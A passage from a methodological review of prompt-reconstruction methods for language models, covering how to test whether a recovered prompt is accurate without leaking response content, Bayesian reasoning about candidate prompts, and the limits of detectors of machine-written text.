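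For the original prompt, the expected difference between the first two columns is zero, because the observed response is itself a random response to that prompt. Any single observed response may be unusual, so a small gap for one prompt means little. But if a method's reconstructions score clearly higher on observed than on fresh responses across a whole test set, the method is fitting details of the responses it was given. Possible causes include carried-over content and a search that keeps whichever candidates happened to match.

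Comparison with fresh responses won't always reveal that a prompt contains an outline. If roof leaks, inverter failure and slow payback were the three risks the model names most often, Candidate C might score 0.45 on fresh responses, which is above the noise floor. The last column would still show a problem, because Candidate C's responses name the same three risks every time and so have a similarity of 0.75 to one another, compared with 0.40 for the original prompt's responses. The Maximum Mean Discrepancy, which takes this lack of variety into account, would be 0.40 + 0.75 − 0.90 = 0.25 instead of about zero.

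A count of distinct answers is easier to interpret. Ten responses to the original prompt might name 12 different risks in total, while ten responses to Candidate C might name only three. A strict format rule can also make responses more alike, so the evaluator should read the prompt before concluding that it contains part of the answer.

### Testing on new inputs

If the original is a template or a system prompt, the evaluator needs to test the reconstruction on inputs that differ from the observed one in relevant ways. Collecting more responses to the same input isn't enough, because a reconstruction that mentions mobile phones will match every response about mobile phones. A laptop is a poor choice after a mobile phone, because much of the same advertising copy would suit both. A garden hose or a tax service would show much more clearly whether the reconstruction still depends on the first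 product.

The evaluator also has to decide where to put a new input if the reconstruction has no slot for it. One fair rule is to add the input on a separate line at the end of every reconstructed prompt. Given a prompt about mobile phones and the input "garden hose", some models will write about the hose anyway. The reconstruction then works with those models, but it still wrongly specifies mobile phones, and another model might write about phones.

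### Counting what comes from the response

Counting doesn't require running the target model. Richter and colleagues break texts into overlapping strings of $n$ characters and calculate how much of the answer's own content appears in the prompt. Adapted to reconstruction, with $\hat{P}$, $P$ and $Y$ for the sets of strings in the reconstructed prompt, the original prompt and the observed response, the measure is

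$$\lambda = \frac{|(\hat{P} \cap Y) \setminus P|}{|Y \setminus P|}$$

The measure is the fraction of strings in the response, excluding those in the original prompt, that also appear in the reconstruction. Excluding the original prompt's strings prevents the measure from penalising an accurate reconstruction when the response repeats the prompt.

Counting whole words makes the calculation easier to follow. Suppose the observed response has 40 distinct words that are not in the original prompt, excluding common words such as "and". Candidate C contains six of them ("roof", "leaks", "inverter", "failure", "slow" and "payback"), so $\lambda$ is 6/40, or 0.15. If a more detailed response had 200 such words, $\lambda$ would be 0.03, although Candidate C would still name all three risks. The evaluator should therefore also report the share of the reconstruction that comes from the response, which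 is 6 of 18 words in both cases.

Richter and colleagues point out that their measure stays low when a prompt rephrases the answer or gives only the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning. For example, a prompt containing "The final answer is 42" repeats almost none of a page of calculations but includes the result. They therefore also instruct the writing model not to copy or rephrase the answer, and reject prompts with phrases that introduce an answer.

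A check for the complete answer can miss partial leaks. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) measured how much of one model's reasoning a second model had to read before it answered a question correctly. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 94.5% of first correct answers came at or after the point where the reasoning gave the solution. On logic puzzles with several parts to the answer, 40.1% came before the full solution had appeared, but the second model had seen 83% of the parts on average when it first got a puzzle right. Similarly, a reconstructed prompt that contains most of an outline may have almost the same effect as one that contains all of it.

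An evaluator can detect rephrased answers by counting facts instead of words. The evaluator lists the questions that the original prompt left open, such as which risks to name, and counts how many of them the reconstructed prompt answers. "Write that water damage, broken electronics and poor returns are risks of home solar panels" contains none of the six words from the response, but it still answers the question of which risks to name. A word count can also record a leak when the request hasn't changed, for example if the response and the reconstruction both use "dangers" where the original used "risks".

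### Why removing copied phrases is not enough

Ignoring phrases that appear in both the prompt and the response can fail to solve the problem, as Cooper's critique of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* shows. The study reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. For each excerpt of a book, GPT-4o wrote a plot summary about half as long, with the events in the same order. The fine-tuned model then expanded each summary into a full passage 100 times. The researchers removed any five-word stretch that was also in the prompt, then counted every remaining run of at least five words that matched the book.

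Cooper illustrates the flaw with an invented passage containing the sentence "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". The summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh, but never uses five words in a row from that sentence. If the model writes the sentence, the study counts all eight words as memorised, although a good writer could have produced it from the summary alone. Cooper doesn't claim that this explains every match. Some of the study's matches run to hundreds of words, which no model could reproduce from a summary by chance.

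Candidate C would pass the same filter. The response has a separate sentence on each risk, so the candidate and the response probably share no new phrase longer than "inverter failure". Removing shared phrases from the regenerated responses before scoring would change little, because most of the similarity comes from sentences the model wrote about the risks it was given.

Cooper's remedy is a negative control, which applies the same measurement where the effect can't exist. For memorisation, the control is books published after the model's training. For reconstruction, the evaluator can have someone summarise the observed response in a sentence and put "Write a text explaining that" in front. This prompt isn't an attempt to recover the original, so its score measures the effect of carried-over content alone. If it scores 0.60 on the observed response, Candidate C's 0.62 is no evidence of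 successful reconstruction.

### Removing the content and running the prompt again

To see what a suspicious detail contributes, the evaluator can replace it with something more general and repeat the test. Candidate C becomes "Write three risks of home solar panels, one sentence each." Suppose its similarity to the observed response falls from 0.62 to 0.37, while its similarity to fresh responses rises from 0.25 to 0.38. This would mean that the named risks had raised the first score and lowered the second, and that the reconstruction is close to the original without them.

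Changing a detail that was in the original prompt gives a different result. If the evaluator removes "one sentence each" and the model starts writing paragraphs, both scores will fall. The evaluator can tell these cases apart by changing one detail at a time. The same replacement rule should apply to every method, because a generous edit can turn a poor reconstruction into a good one.

Limiting the length of reconstructed prompts is simpler, and it works well against quotation, since a prompt of 20 words can't contain a response of 300. The evaluator could set the limit at the 95th percentile of original prompt lengths in the test set, as long as they do so before seeing results. But even a strict limit leaves room for an outline of the response. For example, there are only 1,140 ways to choose three risks from a list of 20, so a few words can specify which three the response covers. Long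 system prompts need a generous limit, which may leave room for a whole response.

### When a detail is a fair inference

Reconstructing a prompt means inferring it from the response, so details taken from the response can be correct. If the response lists exactly three risks in one sentence each, it is reasonable to guess that the prompt asked for that format, but much less reasonable to guess that it mentioned roof leaks. A guess is more reasonable when users are likely to request the detail and the model would rarely produce it without a request.

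Bayes' rule combines the two. Let $R$ mean that the prompt requested the detail and $D$ that the response contains it. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(\text{not } R \mid D)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \cdot \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid \text{not } R)}$$

Suppose that 30% of users asking about such risks specify three, and that the model lists exactly three 20% of the time when nobody has specified a number. Suppose also that 1% of users mention roof leaks and that the model brings them up half the time without being asked. If the model always includes a requested detail and its responses are independent, the probabilities that the prompt contained each request are:

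| Detail | After one response with the detail | After five responses that all have it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three risks | 68% | 99.9% |
| Roof leaks | 2% | 24% |

So the number three belongs in the reconstruction, but roof leaks don't, even if all five responses mention them. If the model rarely mentioned a detail without being asked, such as hail in only 2% of responses, then five responses about hail would make it almost certain that hail was in the prompt or in some other text the model received.

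The evaluator can estimate how often the model includes a detail without being asked for it by repeatedly running the reconstructed prompt with that detail removed and counting the outputs that still contain it. It is harder to estimate how often users request the detail, but a collection of similar prompts can give a rough figure.

A reconstruction can contain carried-over content even when it rests on a fair inference. If the original prompt was "What are the risks of home solar panels?" and the model happened to list three, a reconstruction might reasonably but wrongly ask for three. The evaluator should count this as an error, but separately from details such as roof leaks, which better judgement could have kept out of the prompt. Only more responses could have shown that the number three was a coincidence.

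## Testing a reconstruction when the original prompt is unknown

Outside the laboratory, an investigator usually has a text, a guess at the prompt and perhaps access to the model that may have written the text. They can't compare the guess with the original prompt or collect fresh responses to the original, so the main test left is to run the guess through the model. Even an excellent result doesn't establish that the guess is the original prompt, because a different prompt could have produced the same text.

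### What a re-run measures

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let $y$ be the observed response and $x$ a candidate prompt. Then

$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

The likelihood, $P(y \mid x)$, is the probability that the target model gives the response $y$ to the candidate prompt $x$. The prior, $P(x)$, is the probability that someone would have sent this prompt, judged without looking at the response. The investigator wants to know the posterior, $P(x \mid y)$, which is the probability that the candidate was the original prompt, given the response. It equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by the sum of that product over all possible prompts.

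A closed-loop test provides evidence only about the likelihood, which is the probability that the model would produce the original response from the reconstructed prompt. This evidence is indirect unless the evaluator can read the model's probabilities, because the similarity between the new and original responses is only a proxy for that probability.

Suppose the observed response is the 60-token one about roof leaks, inverter failure and slow payback. The investigator considers a plain request, an unreadable string that a search program fitted to this response, and a prompt that quotes the response. All the numbers are invented.

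| Candidate | Likelihood | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "List three risks of home solar panels in one sentence each." | $10^{-30}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-42}$ |
| Unreadable string of ten tokens | $10^{-28}$ | $10^{-47}$ | $10^{-75}$ |
| "Repeat the following text exactly:" and the response | about 1 | $10^{-46}$ | $10^{-46}$ |

The likelihoods are tiny because any particular 60-token response is improbable, but only their ratios matter. The string's prior is the chance of drawing those ten tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. To send the quoting prompt, a user must already have this exact text and want it repeated. Having the text is assumed to be no more likely than the model writing it ($10^{-42}$), and the chance of then wanting it repeated is set at 1 in 10,000.

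Ranked by likelihood alone, the quoting prompt comes first and the plain request last. When likelihood is multiplied by the prior, the plain request is 10,000 times as probable as the quoting prompt, and the string is too improbable to consider. Quoting a response moves its improbability from the likelihood to the prior, which a re-run doesn't measure.

An investigator can estimate priors only roughly, but a 100-fold error wouldn't change this ranking. Choosing between "List three risks" and "Name three risks" is much harder, because both the likelihoods and the priors are nearly equal. If ten wordings of the request were equally probable, each would have a posterior of about 10%, even though the investigator would be nearly certain what the user asked for.

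People who search for prompts that elicit a particular output face the same problem. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) gives the example of "over the lazy dog", a likely continuation of both "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" and "The quick brown fox jumps". Its method trains a model to propose prompts according to their posterior probability, using the target model's own probability for the prompt as the prior. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue that searches produce unreadable strings because the task has no unique solution. They instead sample prompts from the posterior, which gives readable prompts that still make the desired answer likely.

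A language model's probability for a prompt is a convenient prior, but it measures how ordinary the prompt is as text, not how often people send it to a chatbot. A collection of real prompts or the facts of the case may give a better estimate. For example, if the text comes from a school essay competition, the published essay question should get a much higher prior than a language model would give it.

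### What a one-word response leaves open

Suppose the observed response is "Paris." The prompt could have been "What is the capital of France?", "Where is the Louvre?" or "Which Trojan prince ran off with Helen?", each with an instruction to answer in one word, or any of thousands of other questions. If the model answers each of them with "Paris." at least 90% of the time, their likelihoods differ by at most a factor of 1.11. The posterior therefore depends almost entirely on the prior, and the investigator learns almost nothing from re-running any of these questions.

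Bayes' rule also sets a ceiling. Because a likelihood can't exceed 1,

$$P(x \mid y) \le \frac{P(x)}{P(y)}$$

where $P(y)$ is the overall probability of the response across all the prompts people send. If one prompt in 100,000 gets the response "Paris." and one in a million is exactly "What is the capital of France?", the posterior for that question is at most 10%, however reliably the model answers it.

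More responses to the same hidden prompt hardly help here, because ten answers of "Paris." would favour one of these questions over another by a factor of at most 2.9. Evidence accumulates quickly when responses are longer and more varied. If each response favours one candidate over another by a factor of 2, ten responses favour it by a factor of about 1,000.

Having many possible prompts can be useful. Suhail and colleagues point out that PTP can sample several prompts for one response, which helps with blocking the different prompts that lead to an undesirable output. Blocking them requires a broad set of working prompts, whether or not anyone has used them.

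### Choosing among candidates by re-running them

Some reconstruction methods choose among candidate prompts by re-running them through the original model. Li and Klabjan's method, RPE, scores each candidate by the mean and the maximum word overlap between its output and the five observed responses. It starts with five candidates and revises them over five rounds. Revised prompts replace lower-scoring ones, and RPE returns the prompt with the highest score.

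RPE takes 230 queries per prompt, with about 100,000 tokens of input and 30,000 of output. Only 30 of the queries run a candidate prompt, five at the start and five in each round. The rest are used for guessing, comparing and revising. Training output2prompt takes 1,920,000 queries, but each reconstruction after that needs only 64 responses. RPE therefore takes fewer queries in total for anyone reconstructing fewer than about 11,600 prompts. An investigator with a single text can't use RPE's scoring rule as intended, because the mean and the maximum of one score are the same.

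Inv2A has an optional filter that Ye and colleagues designed for responses that represent their prompt badly. The filter works in four steps:

1. It checks how probable the observed response is under the prompt that Inv2A recovered. If the probability is high enough, it stops.
2. Otherwise, it has the target model rewrite the response in other words with the same meaning.
3. Inv2A recovers a prompt from each rewritten version.
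4. The filter keeps the version whose recovered prompt makes the original response most probable.

It can repeat the search from the best versions. The first step's threshold of 0.5 presumably applies to some per-token average, since a long response almost never has a total probability that high.

About 15% of the test samples triggered the filter. One round, with three rewritten versions, raised the average BLEU score of the recovered prompts from 35.2 to 36.0, and the share that GPT-4o judged similar to the originals from 65.6% to 69.1%. If the whole gain came from that 15%, their average BLEU score rose by about 5 points and their share judged similar by about 23 percentage points. A second round added almost nothing.

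RPE and Inv2A both select candidates by how well they account for the response, with no explicit prior over prompts. Their prompts stay readable because of where the candidates come from. RPE gets them from a general-purpose language model and Inv2A from an encoder trained on real prompts, so strange strings are seldom considered. This is a weak safeguard against prompts that include part of the answer, since those can be fluent too.

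### Why the selection score can't be the result

A method that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will tend to keep one that was lucky. Suppose RPE's 30 candidates all had an expected score of 0.40, and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 30 scores would be about 0.50 on average, but if the investigator ran the winning prompt again, it would score about 0.40. RPE doesn't rerun winning prompts during the search, so a candidate that had a lucky first run keeps its score from round to round.

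Running the winning prompt many more times removes this part of the error, but not the advantage the prompt gains from fitting peculiarities of the observed responses. Detecting that advantage requires responses that weren't used to make or choose the prompt. Li and Klabjan avoid the problem in their published comparison by reporting similarity to the original prompts, which the search never uses, but an investigator without the original prompt can't do this.

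In *DPIC*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2023) took answers written by GPT-4 and Claude 3, had a model guess the question behind each one, and regenerated answers from both the guessed and the true questions. On average, the answers to the guessed questions were closer to the original texts. In their published example, the true question asks for an explanation of a spatial index. The guess also asks how such an index helps to store and search geometric data, a detail taken from the answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that short prompts leave the model free to vary its answer, while a prompt made from the answer restricts it. The closer match in content suits their aim of detecting machine-written text, but for someone trying to recover the question, it means that an inaccurate guess can score higher than the true question.

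If the investigator has several responses to the same hidden prompt, they should set some aside before making the first guess. With ten, they might use six to make and choose the reconstruction and four to test it. Comparing the four with one another also gives a rough noise floor without access to the original prompt. Additional responses improve the reconstruction less and less (output2prompt barely improved between 64 and 256), so any beyond what the method needs are more useful in the test. For a system prompt, the investigator should divide the responses by user query, so that the test covers queries the reconstruction method has never seen.

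If the investigator has only five responses, setting aside two for testing may hurt the reconstruction. The investigator can instead repeat the whole process five times, leaving out a different response each time and testing on it. The average score describes how well the method does on this kind of prompt. It isn't a score for the final prompt, which is made from all five responses and so has none left to test it on.

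A single response allows only a weaker check. The investigator runs the candidate 99 times, adds the observed response, and ranks all 100 responses by their average similarity to the other 99. If the candidate is the original prompt, the observed response is equally likely to take any rank. It would land among the lowest five only 5% of the time, so a rank that low is evidence against the candidate. A middle rank is little evidence for the candidate, because a vague prompt such as "Write something about home solar panels" could also produce one, and a prompt built from the response has an unfair advantage. Reconstructing the prompt from one half of a long text and testing it on the other half doesn't solve this, because the halves share a topic and many details.

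### Different internal states, overlapping responses

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that language models almost surely map different prompts to different internal states, the lists of numbers a model computes before it chooses a token. The proof covers these states, not the text the model outputs, so it doesn't guarantee that a prompt can be identified exactly from that text. They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In a test on GPT-2 Small, their algorithm, SipIt, recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds.

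SipIt uses the internal states at every position, and someone who has only the response has none of them. Nikolaou and colleagues do not offer an efficient way to recover a prompt from its last state alone, and leave that to future work. They describe response-based methods as approximate.

The proof doesn't extend to one sampled text because different states give different probabilities for the same tokens. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every prompt can produce every response, however rarely. A response can change the odds between two prompts but can't rule either out. Some services exclude unlikely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software excludes all but one. In these cases, a response can rule out a candidate prompt that would never have produced it, apart from rounding errors. A match still doesn't prove that the candidate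 is right, because many other prompts may give the same text.

Two known prompts can be easy to tell apart. In one of Melamed and colleagues' examples, a guess that rephrased the original prompt had a KL divergence of 5.3 from it. If that figure uses natural logarithms, a typical response is about 200 times more probable under the original than under the guess, so a single response would usually be enough to distinguish them. If the divergence were 0.05, reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 92 responses.

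This assumes that the investigator has the model's probabilities and has already thought of the original prompt. In practice, they have to find it among an enormous number of possible wordings. The more wordings they try, the more likely a wrong one will fit a single response better than the original does.

### Deciding whether a machine wrote a text

Several detectors of machine-written text use all or part of the closed loop. Like IPAD, DPIC regenerates the text from a guessed prompt and compares the two versions. Two language-model answers to similar prompts should resemble each other more than a model's answer resembles a person's.

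Similarity alone is a poor guide to whether a text was machine-written. When Chen and colleagues tested IPAD on student-style essays, they compared each essay with the text regenerated from its reconstructed prompt. A threshold on embedding similarity recognised 95.2% of the machine-written essays but only 61.2% of the human ones. Asking ChatGPT to compare the texts was worse, recognising 64.5% of the machine-written essays and 33.2% of the human ones. A classifier trained on such pairs recognised 100% and 99.7%, respectively.

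The classifier did less well on kinds of text it hadn't trained on. Chen and colleagues report its performance on these as AUROC, the probability that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human one. AUROC averaged 95.3% over four kinds of text and three kinds of attack, and was lowest for reviews, at 89.3%. IPAD answers only yes or no, so if ties count as half, these figures are the average of its success rates on human and machine-written texts. They therefore don't show how often it would mistake human text for machine-written text.

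With ChatGPT guessing and answering the prompts, DPIC's average AUROC was 96.3% for texts by ChatGPT, 97.3% for GPT-4 and 98.8% for Claude 3. Guessing and re-running the prompts may explain only part of this performance. On stories by ChatGPT, AUROC was 98.2% when DPIC's classifier received the full embeddings of the original and regenerated texts, but 89.8% when it received only the distance between them. With the full embeddings, the classifier can also learn what machine-written text looks like without comparing the two texts.

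Accurate detection doesn't show that the guessed prompts are right. For machine-written essays, IPAD's guesses had an average BLEU score of 24 out of 100 against the original prompts, yet its classifier made almost no mistakes. IPAD also produces a prompt for every text, including human-written texts that never had one. In a small study, nine of ten participants rated their trust in the system 4 or 5 out of 5 after seeing the predicted prompt and the regenerated text. A teacher judging an accused student might find such a prompt just as persuasive, even though it would look much the same if the student had written the essay.

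Two newer detectors don't try to recover the prompt. In *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a small model write a title for the text and measure how much the title helps it predict each token. A classifier then looks for patterns in these and related measurements. On texts that a model had rewritten, polished or expanded, this method averaged an F1 score of 94%, compared with 74% for the best earlier detector. Titles from other texts worked less well, so the match in topic matters. But Hao and colleagues say that a good fit doesn't imply that the title was the original prompt.

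In *Once a Response, Always a Response*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) put the same prefix before every text, stating that what follows is an AI assistant's reply to a user. Their detector, EchoPrompt, compares the text's probability under a chat model given this prefix with its probability under the base model (the version before chat training) without the prefix. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, it caught 82% of machine-written texts on average. A detector can therefore work well without providing any information about what the user asked for.

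Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of human-written essays, it can produce many false accusations. If 500 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, EchoPrompt would flag about 409 of them along with 95 by humans, so nearly one in five flagged essays would be written by humans. The error rate can also change once someone edits the text. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), a detector called Fast-DetectGPT often rated the opening of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence as more machine-like than versions that language models had reworked under various instructions. Turing's paragraph is famous, so it may be unusually predictable to models, and Fast-DetectGPT doesn't use a reconstructed prompt. Still, an investigator needs error rates for texts like the one in question. Most published rates also come from models far behind those of late 2026.

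### What an investigator can state

The weakest claim an investigator can make is that the text is consistent with a certain prompt. To support it, the investigator names the model and its settings, runs the prompt many times, and shows that the observed text isn't unusual among the responses. Many other prompts would pass the same test, so consistency alone should never be treated as evidence of what someone typed. Showing that the text is inconsistent with a prompt is often more useful. If a user claims to have sent a particular prompt and the model never produces anything like the text in 1,000 runs, the user's claim is doubtful, unless the model has changed or its original context included other text.

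A stronger claim is that one prompt is more likely than named alternatives. Give and colleagues imagined an article arguing that France is the worst country in the world. To test whether the user asked for that argument or just for an article about France, an investigator can run each prompt 1,000 times and count the articles that make the argument. Suppose nearly all the responses to the slanted prompt make it and none of the responses to the neutral prompt do. The rate for the neutral prompt is then below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an article making the argument is at least 330 times as likely under the slanted prompt. If the investigator thinks neutral requests are 50 times as common, the final odds are still at least 6.6 to 1 that the user asked for the slant.

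This comparison needs only counts, so it works on services that hide their probabilities. It tests what was requested rather than the exact wording. The odds apply only to the alternatives tested. A hidden system prompt or an earlier message could also have supplied the slant, so the investigator should test those possibilities too or say that they are untested. The report should state the alternatives, the factor by which the evidence favours one of them, and the assumed priors, so that readers with different priors can recalculate the odds.

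The investigator almost always needs evidence from outside the response to claim that the prompt has been identified. The provider's log would be enough, as would stored internal states from which SipIt could recover the text. If the provider kept only a cryptographic hash of the prompt (a short code computed from its exact characters), the investigator could compute the hash of each candidate and look for a match. A match would identify the exact wording, whereas similar responses could not, however many there were.
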